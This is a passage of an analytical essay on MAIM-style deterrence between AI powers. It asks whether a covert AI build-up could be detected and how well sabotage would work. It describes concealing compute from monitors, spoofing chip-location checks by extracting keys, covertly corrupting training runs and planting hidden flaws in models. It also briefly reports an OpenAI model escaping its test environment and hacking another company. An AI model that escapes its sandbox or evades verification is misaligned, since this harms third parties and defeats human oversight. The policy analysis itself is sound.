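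The punishment differs too. In a price war, each firm is doing what suits it best, given that the others are competing. Racing in return is the nearest equivalent in AI, whereas a rival needs some further reason to carry out sabotage or a supply cut-off. But a rival can aim its counter-move at the state it suspects, which is an advantage over the firms in the model, who punish everybody because they can't single out a cheat.

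### Why not forgive and start again?

No single firm gains by sitting out a price war, but all of them would gain by agreeing to call it off. Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation. If both sides would be better off without the punishment and can talk to each other, they may well agree to skip it, and a gainer that expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

Renegotiation can weaken even the credible threat of a rival with L = 8. Suppose the gainer, once caught, offers to scrap its secret data centre. The rival accepts, because both sides would then end at 0, whereas carrying out the threat would leave the gainer at −6 and the rival at −5. The gainer has therefore lost nothing by trying. With d = 0.6 and q = 0.8, it avoids a response 52% of the time and keeps its gain of 4, so the attempt is worth about 2.1 on average.

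Green and Porter argue that ignoring low prices would destroy the cartel. This is only a partial answer, because it gives the firms a reason not to ignore low prices regularly, but each time they can still tell themselves that doing it once won't matter.

A better answer is a settlement that hurts the gainer less than the counter-move would but still enough to deter it from trying. If there are no false alarms, a caught gainer has to lose more than about 4.3 for the threat to deter it, and it would accept any settlement in which it lost less than 6. It might lose 5 in total by surrendering chips to the rival and paying for inspections. Both sides would avoid the counter-move, and deterrence would survive. If the rival received part of that 5, it would also have less reason to let the gainer off. But unlike chips, an algorithm can't be fully surrendered, because the gainer's engineers will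 still know how it works.

Real cartels tolerate a good deal of cheating. Bernheim and Madsen describe how producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, spent much of 1993 and 1994 discussing why their European prices were below target, and eventually blamed particular members for undercutting. The cartel briefly suspended sales to push the price back up, but the record shows no sign that it punished those members.

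A citric acid cartel held special meetings about one member it suspected of undercutting, apparently without changing the deal, and was in disarray by 1995. Bernheim and Madsen cite a survey of 22 European Commission cartel rulings from 2000 to 2005. It classed nine of the cartels as discordant, with members frequently breaking the agreement, and only six as running smoothly.

Bernheim and Madsen think that such tolerance can be part of a healthy cartel. In their model, firms too impatient to sustain perfect collusion put up with some poaching of customers above a price floor and would harshly punish poaching at or below it. A rival could treat AI similarly, overlooking small violations and saving the counter-move for a build-up large enough to threaten it. The gainer would then presumably build up to that threshold, so the rival would have to set it well below what it fears. The rival would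 also need to tell small violations from large ones, which is easier with prices than with secret research.

### Attacking without proof

A rival that doubts its own intelligence reports may also attack before it has any proof. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in arms, which it can choose not to make. Such shifts therefore don't always lead to preventive war, though scholars had often treated them as enough to cause one. If an adversary can see the state's decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the adversary can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Because the adversary knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

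In the example, 76 of the 100 suspected states set off no alarm, and four of those 76 are building up unseen. There is therefore about a 5% chance that a state with no alarm is building up, so attacking it is worthwhile only if L exceeds 95. A rival with L below 20 does not attack even after an alarm, one with L between 20 and 95 attacks only after an alarm, and one with L above 95 attacks even without one.

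A rival convinced that AI would be decisive could easily have an L above 95. A high L made the rival's threat more credible in the two-step game, but here it removes the gainer's reason to hold back, since the rival will attack either way.

Debs and Monteiro also make their argument in a guest post on the causes of the Iraq War. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that investigators later found Iraq had given up years earlier.

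Uncertainty may also make states more patient. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that standard models predict too much war because they assume that states know how power will shift, when in practice states have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. *Known Unknowns* deals with a different uncertainty, about whether the other side is arming at all. A government might be fairly sure that a hidden AI project exists and still wait, because it doubts that the project will shift power much. Waiting is harder to defend if the government believes that it would learn the size of the shift too late to respond.

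### The reward for hiding

So far d has been fixed, but the gainer can do a lot to lower it. Without a threat it would have no reason to, because it would win 4 whether or not anyone was watching, and hiding costs money. Once the rival threatens to respond with q = 0.8, building up in plain sight brings an average of −4. If the gainer can get d down to 0.3, building up brings an average of 1.6. If there were no false alarms, the gainer could then spend anything less than 1.6 on hiding and still do better than by holding back.

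A harsher threat makes hiding more valuable. Cutting d by ten points is worth 0.8 to the gainer when h = 6, but 3.2 when h = 36. This further weakens the argument for rare but heavy penalties, because heavier penalties themselves push detection down. What the rival monitors also matters, because counting chips gives the gainer more reason to put its effort into algorithms or keep its best model in-house.

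Members of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of the 1920s, behaved much like this. According to Bernheim and Madsen, they evaded the price rules with kickbacks and indirect discounts. When the others found out, the offender apologised and stopped, the institute banned the practice, and members found another way around the rules. The cartel still held up fairly well.

Hiding can also shrink the project. A gainer that scatters its chips across small sites may train more slowly and end up with a weaker model. If a project small enough to bring d down to 0.3 is worth 1.5, the average result of building up is −0.3 and the gainer holds back. If it is worth 2, the average is just above zero and the gainer goes ahead. Even then, the threat has halved the size of the build-up, which may be enough for a rival that mainly fears a decisive lead.

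A state that is keeping to the rules may also conceal its ordinary data centres if large ones attract false alarms, which would make concealment weaker evidence of guilt. The rival could counter this by promising not to act against any site that the other state declares and opens to inspection. That would lower f for cooperating states and make undeclared sites more suspicious. But the declaring state would be giving its adversary a list of targets, so it would have to trust the promise.

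## Would a hidden AI build-up be found in time?

In the running example, a rival that responds to 80% of the build-ups it sees has to see more than half of them in time. Whether a government could do that depends on what the gainer is hiding. A secret data centre needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity, but a better training algorithm may need nothing the laboratory didn't already have.

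### Power, heat and construction

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts. Its standard eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including memory, processors and fans. A hidden site with 500,000 H100s would therefore draw about 640 megawatts, roughly as much as half a million American homes, not counting the building's cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site with the same computing power might need half as much electricity. It would still need a large substation or its own power plant.

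Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and infrared satellites can detect hot cooling equipment, so a careful builder would plan for that. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which the Chinese government puts a secret AI project underneath a hydroelectric station. This location would help hide the project because the station could power the chips before its electricity reached the public grid, and the river could carry away the heat. In a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres a second, 640 megawatts would warm the water by about 0.15°C. The chips would use less than 3% of the capacity of a dam the size of Three Gorges, which can generate 22,500 megawatts.

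Satellites would have a better chance of spotting a bunker during construction, when excavators, spoil heaps and new roads are hard to conceal. But an analyst who sees a large hole next to a dam still has to guess what will go in it. Engineers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a handful of unremarkable data centres could replace one enormous one. This makes ordinary-looking buildings more useful than bunkers to anyone hiding a build-up, and is a reason to doubt the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that undeclared data centres would be easy to spot. Tracking AI chips looks more promising, because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them.

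### Following the chips

American rules already require exporters to trace who will end up using their products. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in how the government enforces this and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries between the manufacturer and the user. The buyers it lists look harmless on paper, since a customs officer reading the shipping documents would see a university buying a server. Minzu University of China, for instance, awarded a contract for a facial recognition server as part of a "smart classroom" project. Another university on the list had worked as a supplier to a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

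Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the middle estimate, filling a site with 500,000 chips would take more than three and a half years, even if every smuggled chip went there. Newer chips would shorten this, since each one counts as several H100s.

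China also makes its own AI chips, which never cross a border, so American customs records can't help find a Huawei chip that travels from a factory in Shanghai to a mountain in Sichuan. Outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips the country has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the total at 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by SCSP and the private intelligence firm Strider, projected total Chinese computing capacity well above the government's own targets. With a baseline this uncertain, a few hundred thousand missing chips could easily fall within the margin of error.

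Even a perfect count of chips might not reveal a build-up, because a government could carry one out by bringing together chips that everyone already knew about. CSIS argues for measuring whether China can bring together enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories, rather than national totals.

### People

A large project also needs skilled engineers, who are scarce. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. This clue is weaker today, because an AI researcher who stops publishing may have joined a company. But people would still notice if a few hundred specialists left their jobs within a few months and moved to a remote province.

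Recruiting one of them would be more useful than any amount of satellite imagery. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also create a great deal of noise and disinformation, and concludes that human sources will matter more. It also expects counterintelligence services to use AI to predict where foreign case officers will meet their agents. Recruiting human sources, the best way to find a hidden project, may therefore be getting both more valuable and more dangerous.

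### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other inspect their data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, the two governments would send auditors to chip factories and control where new chips went. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to miss, and the governments would trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The project's forecasters think these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

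The scenario puts the world's total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. A single secret project would probably get fewer. According to a passage that readers of AI Futures Project quote from its supplement on covert projects, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario's hidden site is smaller, at about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Roughly half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one.

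How much delay that ratio implies depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, which is a big assumption, 200 times less compute would make progress about 60 times slower, with an interval of about 18 to 120. Work that the leading laboratories could finish in one year at full speed would then take the hidden site decades.

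The scenario is more favourable to the cheat than that. It has the hidden project reaching superintelligence in about 2044, about fourteen years after the agreement takes full effect. The difference presumably comes from the agreement's rule that laboratories must publish their research, which the hidden project's engineers can read. Since they can't get more chips that way, the forecasters want the legal projects to improve mainly by adding compute, so that any research that reaches the hidden project is less useful. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take more than a decade before the hidden chips could yield a decisive strategic advantage. If chips wear out after about five years of heavy use, as some critics of the scenario believe, the project would also have to keep smuggling replacements.

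These figures are useful, but they assume that an agreement already exists, that the United States carries out its side competently, and that China starts diverting chips only a year beforehand. A rival acting alone would have no auditors in the gainer's factories and no access to the gainer's sales records, so it could lose track of far more than 1.5%. Members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects, and they think further work could improve the analysis a lot.

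The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not attempt one. A reader raised a good objection in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog. If the agreement slows the United States, China gains by signing it whether or not its secret project succeeds, so it has little to lose by trying. In the running example, g would include more than the chance of winning outright.

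Kokotajlo argues that anyone who believes a small hidden site could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that the big, publicly known laboratories, with vastly more chips, could do it in a few months. Small secret projects are frightening only if AI progress needs little compute, and in that case the known projects are more frightening.

If there is no agreement and nobody is holding back, a hidden site with a quarter of one percent of the world's chips would fall behind the open laboratories even if nobody found it. A gainer hoping for a decisive lead would do better to use the huge data centres that everyone can already see and hide what goes on inside them. Without an agreement, a rival should therefore look mainly for hidden work at known sites.

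### Algorithms and models that nobody releases

A company could move half its chips from answering customers' questions to automated AI research without changing its building, buying more chips or hiring anyone. Its electricity use would also stay about the same, so satellite images, customs data and power records would not reveal the change.

Outsiders can't test a model that its owner keeps in-house. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which was not available for others to try. He said China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. He also expects the motive for theft to grow, since the best models now give their owners a tactical edge in cybersecurity.

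In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold uses problems like these to argue against MAIM in general. He thinks its designers rely too heavily on chips, compute and data centres, when new algorithms, model architectures or ways of learning from less data could matter as much. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost much less and needed less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

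DeepSeek is good evidence that counting chips can mislead. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide a decisive lead, because DeepSeek wasn't hiding and didn't have such a lead. It published a technical report on the underlying model weeks before releasing R1, which roughly matched the best American systems. American officials mostly failed to take in what was already public. A state determined to build a lead in secret would publish nothing, so officials would have even less information.

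Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might be over before an intelligence service understood it clearly. The number of places to watch makes this harder, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, many of them at several sites. Chinese companies are hard to spy on because they have close ties to a state that is good at catching spies. Arnold thinks China has the easier job of spying for now because security at Western laboratories is so lax, although Chinese companies reveal some information by releasing many of their models openly.

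He takes both false alarms and missed build-ups seriously. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. That could start a needless conflict, and false alarms also weaken the gainer's reason to hold back, as the running example showed. Analysts might also count the chips correctly but miss a powerful new architecture, which could let China take the lead.

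Hendrycks has replied that handing AI research over to AI systems would take months rather than days, and that a rival would notice. The first claim has held up well so far, since the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research took about six months. The second is less certain. A government hiding a build-up would stop its laboratories from publishing such figures, so its rival would have to learn of the change by hacking a computer or from an employee who talked. With thousands of staff involved, that is quite likely to happen, but detection would depend on spying rather than on anything built into the technology.

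A spy who can measure an AI project's progress can also copy it, because the files that show how far a laboratory has got are often the ones worth stealing. A state that finds an intruder in its network can't tell whether he came to check its progress or to steal its work, and Arnold fears that each side will assume the worst. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying on each other's missiles, but photographing a missile silo didn't let a spy copy the missile.

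Sometimes an AI system's behavior reveals capabilities that were secret. 80,000 Hours recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face. Outsiders learned more about what OpenAI's systems could do from that attack than they would have from years of satellite images. But rivals can't count on such accidents, and whoever was hiding a build-up would presumably try to blame somebody else for one.

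Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures scenario, compares this problem with nuclear warning systems. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. Evidence of a dangerous jump in AI would be more like a panel of experts, who often disagree, announcing that a launch might have happened. The comparison seems right, and better access would only partly fix the problem. Kokotajlo himself points out that a laboratory could present dangerous training as harmless safety research, and that government auditors might not know enough to see through it. Monthly audits would also leave the laboratory free to do as it liked between visits. He therefore wants research logs published continuously, where competitors and foreign governments could read them.

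### How long the rival has

"In time" means before the gainer has something it can use and copy. So d depends on how long the build-up takes as well as on how good the rival's spies are. Suppose the rival has the same chance of discovering the build-up each month, independently of earlier months. The table shows the chance that the rival discovers it in time.

| Time until the build-up pays off | 1% chance a month | 5% chance a month | 10% chance a month |
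|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 1 year | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 2 years | 21% | 71% | 92% |
| 10 years | 70% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

With q at 0.8 and no false alarms, the rival needs d above 50%. Even a poor intelligence service would be good enough against a secret data centre that needs ten years. But a laboratory could turn a hidden algorithm into a usable lead in three months. A service with a 10% chance of detecting it each month would miss almost three such build-ups in four, and would need a monthly chance of about 21% to get d above 50%.

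These numbers overstate the rival's chance of finding a build-up in time, because leaders rarely act on the day the first report arrives. Analysts have to confirm it and ministers have to debate it. If that takes three months, the rival has to discover a year-long build-up within the first nine months, and a 5% monthly chance of discovery gives a d of 37% instead of 46%. A three-month build-up would be finished before the rival could act.

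The real monthly chance of detection would change over time. It would probably be highest while the gainer was building the site and moving chips, and lower once the site was finished. A rival that missed the construction of a secret site could not count on finding it later.

### How long past programmes stayed hidden

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or keep biological weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. Convincing proof reached the West only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

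Western governments had clues long before that. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. The American government publicly questioned this the next year, but some respected scientists found it plausible, and the argument continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and the building looks the same from above in either case. AI data centres are ambiguous in the same way, which makes Biopreparat a discouraging precedent.

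The response to the defection is discouraging too. Britain and the United States mostly raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted good relations with him. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had kept up a huge violation for some fifteen years and faced few consequences even after its rivals knew. So q was low as well as d.

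Three secret nuclear sites were discovered before they started operating. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced in 2009 that Iran was building another inside a mountain near Qom. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, and Israel had photographs from inside the building by 2007. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images about two years earlier, but couldn't tell what it was for until they had photographs of the interior.

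Iraq hid its nuclear programme better. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and were right about what they saw there, but Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere by a method they weren't looking for. They uncovered that work only after Iraq had lost the war, with help from a defector.

This record suggests that states do find secret facilities, but typically after years, and often because a person talked. That was soon enough for Natanz, because enriching uranium also takes years. It would be soon enough for a small AI project under a dam, if the estimates of a decade are anywhere near right, but much too late for an algorithm that gave its owner a lead within months. The record also makes searches look more successful than they are, since it can't include programmes that nobody ever discovered.

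### When inspection reveals too much

If both sides opened their laboratories to inspectors, neither would need to rely on defectors. But states seldom agree to arms control, even though an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the obstacle. An agreement needs enough of it to prove that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can show an enemy where and how to attack. In their account, if proof requires more monitoring than a state can safely allow, there is no deal, even when both sides would prefer one to racing.

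They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The difficulty is clearest in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had to convince the United States that he had no forbidden weapons, but inspectors who could go anywhere would also learn how his bodyguards and security services worked, and he had good reason to think Washington wanted him gone.

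A gainer that meant to keep its word about AI might still refuse inspections, as the running example can show. The rival with L = 3 and c = 5 would rather live with a build-up than respond. Suppose inspections give it the exact layout of every data centre, so that it could wreck them quickly and with less risk to itself, and c falls to 2. Its threat to respond to a build-up is now credible, which the inspections were meant to help achieve, but it could also threaten the same data centres over a trade dispute or an island.

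AI inspections might also leak the technology they are meant to check. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to look for forbidden methods also learns the permitted ones, which gives away much more than a count of missiles does. The state with the lead has the most to lose from this.

Inspections can still work under Coe and Vaynman's argument. The superpowers agreed to count missile launchers, first by satellite and later through visits, because they could check the number without learning much that would help them destroy the submarines. For AI, the practical problem is finding similar measurements.

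### What verification technology can do today

Some of the tools for checking chips remotely already exist. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can produce a signed report showing that they are genuine and running approved firmware. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested. This check requires no visit and need not reveal the exact address, so it suits a government nervous about disclosure. Its weak point is the secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so that a chip moved out of Singapore, for example, would still appear to be there.

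Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In a method Shavit proposed in 2023, the chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model's current state during training. The owner later hands over a record of the training, and an inspector re-runs a few randomly chosen parts of it to check that the fingerprints match. An owner who had secretly trained something else could not produce a matching record. If the re-run takes place on a machine that neither side can copy data from, the inspector can confirm that the record is true without getting a copy of the model. Researchers have tested parts of such schemes, but no two governments have used one on each other.

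Supporters of an agreement are fairly confident about closing the gap. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring equipment for data centres would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, which is cheap if the equipment works. But AI Futures Project lists privacy-protecting audits, along with lie detectors, among the technologies it hopes someone will speed up, and says that equipment to restrict existing data centres to running finished models still needs more work.

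The current design also doesn't protect privacy very well. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the design would put optical taps on most of the world's AI computing and let governments read the traffic as plain text. In an economy that ran on AI, that traffic would include nearly every business plan and political strategy. The critique mainly concerns governments watching their own citizens, but a foreign inspector with the same taps would pose the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

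All of these tools also depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A fingerprint check can show that a declared data centre trained only what its owner said it did, but it can't cover chips that never arrived there. Inspectors in Iraq were in a similar position in 1990. To account for the missing chips, a rival would need counts from the chip factories, which only the gainer's government can allow, or the spies and satellites it would have used anyway.

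## What could a rival do in response, and what would it cost both sides?

A rival that finds a build-up still needs a way to respond. In the running example, every counter-move caused a loss of 6 for the gainer and 5 for the rival, but real losses vary enormously. Sabotaging a training run might set the gainer back a few weeks and do the rival almost no harm, while a missile strike on the data center running it could start a war.

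### What MAIM proposes

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a rival close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger everyone's survival if it lost control of its system and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. A state therefore has reason to fear the project whether or not it trusts the rival's engineers to keep control, so L is high either way. The rival's allies might be afraid too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that friendly states would suffer just as much if the system escaped control.

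Hendrycks and colleagues expect a frightened state to act before the project is finished, and they order its options from least to most escalatory. It would start by spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, or it could steal the model. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, followed by physical strikes, which they think are probably unnecessary. The most extreme options are to attack many data centres at once or to threaten things unrelated to AI.

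Hendrycks and colleagues compare this kind of deterrence to the nuclear standoff, which also had to be maintained. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They also want governments to state which responses they consider more serious than others, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put big data centres far from cities and improve the tools of cyber-sabotage so that leaders do not have to use missiles.

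To keep inspections from revealing secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system. A laboratory that knows its rival is developing better sabotage tools will also be reluctant to allow the rival's software on site.

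### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they advise states to maintain it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney separates these claims. "Descriptive MAIM" is the forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. "Normative MAIM" is the recommendation to try to bring this standoff about, because it is the safest route to superintelligence likely to be available.

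Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If China expects that, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

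He presents that 25% as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But his second step already includes such a delay, so the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of it. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. These are one analyst's estimates, and the steps affect each other. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

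The recommendation depends on values as well as forecasts. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war more than a bad AI outcome may not. Delaney shows that supporters and opponents of MAIM would want opposite policies. Opponents would harden data centres and promise severe retaliation. Supporters would build data centres where an attack would kill few people, and would not give them the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could see what was happening and hack them rather than bomb them.

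That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' wish for laboratories to protect their models from terrorists, because a laboratory would have to keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese intelligence. There may be a gap in its defences that is easy for a great power to exploit and hard for a criminal gang, but nobody could be sure that only the great power would use it.

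Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original proposal blurs forecast and recommendation. A defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on their article that the original paper could have been clearer. The defender thinks large AI projects are vulnerable today, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable even if future AI needs less computing power or moves into fortified buildings. That seems the most sensible reading, but it makes MAIM less of a default than the original paper suggests, because states would have to maintain the standoff by choosing not to protect their own property.

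### How mutual is the harm?

The "mutual" in MAIM means that each side can sabotage the other's AI projects, not that a single act of sabotage hurts both, as tipping over Schelling's boat would. A state whose hackers spoil a foreign training run loses some money, its secret access to the network, and perhaps a software flaw it had been saving. Most of the harm to the saboteur comes from the victim's response.

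Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme rather than to a nuclear counterstrike. This makes the threat more believable. If retaliation again accounts for 4 of the 5 points in c, a 25% chance that the gainer identifies the saboteur and hits back lowers the rival's expected loss to 2. Even a rival with L = 3 would then respond. It would hold back only if it put the chance of retaliation above 50%.

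Keeping sabotage secret weakens it as a warning, though. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes an attack easier to hide. A gainer that blames a bug will fix the bug and start again without learning how determined its rival is. Gainers might still hold back if they knew in general that ambitious projects tended to be sabotaged, but they could know that only if some of the sabotage had become known.

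Stealing the model would require even less sacrifice from the rival, which would end up better off unless the gainer retaliated. The same commenter counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft could be a good response to a hidden lead, and the gainer would easily believe that its rival would try it. But the gainer keeps its own copy, so both governments would then have a system that the rival considered too dangerous for one to have. If sharing the model reduces the gainer's benefit from 4 to 1, building up is still better for the gainer than holding back.

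### Would sabotage hurt enough?

Successful sabotage may leave a state roughly where it would have been if it had never started its AI programme. The state loses the programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise this objection in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote.

In the example, suppose sabotage wrecks the project and the gainer loses only the 1 it had spent on it. Then h falls from 6 to 1, and the chance of detection and response (dq) needed to deter the gainer rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A rival certain to respond would have to detect more than four in five build-ups. A rival with only an 80% chance of responding to a build-up it detected (q = 0.8) could not deter the gainer even if it detected every one.

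Sabotage can also fail. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a determined project, and point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. They add that a state unsure whether its sabotage would work can't make a convincing threat. If the rival saw every build-up and always responded, but its sabotage worked only 70% of the time, building up would still be worth 0.5 to the gainer on average.

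Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. The racing state would have to spend money protecting itself, leaving less for research. If its rival tied threats to especially dangerous methods, such as handing all AI research over to AI, the racing state might choose safer ones. And a state that kept fortifying its laboratories despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

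These benefits are large in the example. Building up was worth 4 to the gainer when nobody interfered but only 0.5 under unreliable sabotage, so modest extra spending on security could make the project not worth pursuing, unless the security stopped too much of the sabotage. But this is now an argument for slowing a build-up rather than deterring it. A rival that only slows a build-up has to keep attacking and risk retaliation each time, whereas one that deters it never has to carry out its threat.

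Sabotage might also do damage that outlasts the attack. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so. American generals might then hesitate to rely on those models, which would make it harder to turn an AI lead into a military advantage. A false claim would take China very little effort, but it would work only while the laboratory could not check its own model, and only if China's hackers had a reputation for successful break-ins.

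### How long sabotage delays a project

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of this kind. It damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while control-room screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010.

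The effect of the sabotage is unusually easy to trace because international inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges. Iran had about 4,900 enriching uranium in the spring of 2009, about 3,800 by early 2010, and about 4,800 again that November. Its monthly output of enriched uranium still rose over the period because the remaining machines worked better. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Barzashka, who examined the inspectors' figures in 2013, found little sign of a delay that long and thought the attack might have helped Iran in the end by exposing weaknesses it could fix.

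The inspectors' figures show that Iran recovered from Stuxnet's visible damage within about a year. It kept going, and by late 2013 it had installed around 19,000 centrifuges. The figures don't prove that the delay was small, because Iran might have expanded faster without the worm. Stuxnet wasn't meant as a deterrent, since its makers were trying to keep it secret, but it counts against the idea that a state will abandon a programme it values after one act of sabotage.

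An AI training run should be easier to restart than a hall of broken centrifuges. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an attack that crashed the run might set them back only days. Quiet corruption could set them back much further, because it would also spoil the saved copies. The developer would lose roughly as much time as the corruption went unnoticed, perhaps a whole run of several months. After that the developer would check more carefully, as Iran did.

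Destroying chips would delay a project for longer, but only if the rival destroyed most of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold. If that is right, a year's research would take six years after an attack that destroyed 90% of the project's compute. Less destructive attacks would cause shorter delays if smaller cuts slow research in proportion.

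| Share of the gainer's research compute destroyed | Time to do one year's research |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 13 months |
| 50% | about 21 months |
| 75% | about 35 months |
| 90% | 72 months |

A gainer that spreads its chips equally over ten sites would lose only a tenth of them if one site were destroyed. It could also move chips from other work to research. A laboratory that normally uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers could lose the research half, switch the other half over, and continue its research at full speed. It would lose its customers' business, but a government that expected a decisive lead might willingly cover the lost revenue. To prevent this, the rival would also have to attack the data centres that serve the public, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope to spare.

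The gainer could also build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a giant underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as one above ground and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. It would be hard to cool and nearly impossible to enlarge tenfold later, and insiders could still sabotage it. These are good reasons for a state in a hurry not to bury its largest data centre. They matter less for a small project under a dam, or for a government that starts digging several years before it needs the space.

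### What happened to data centres in 2026

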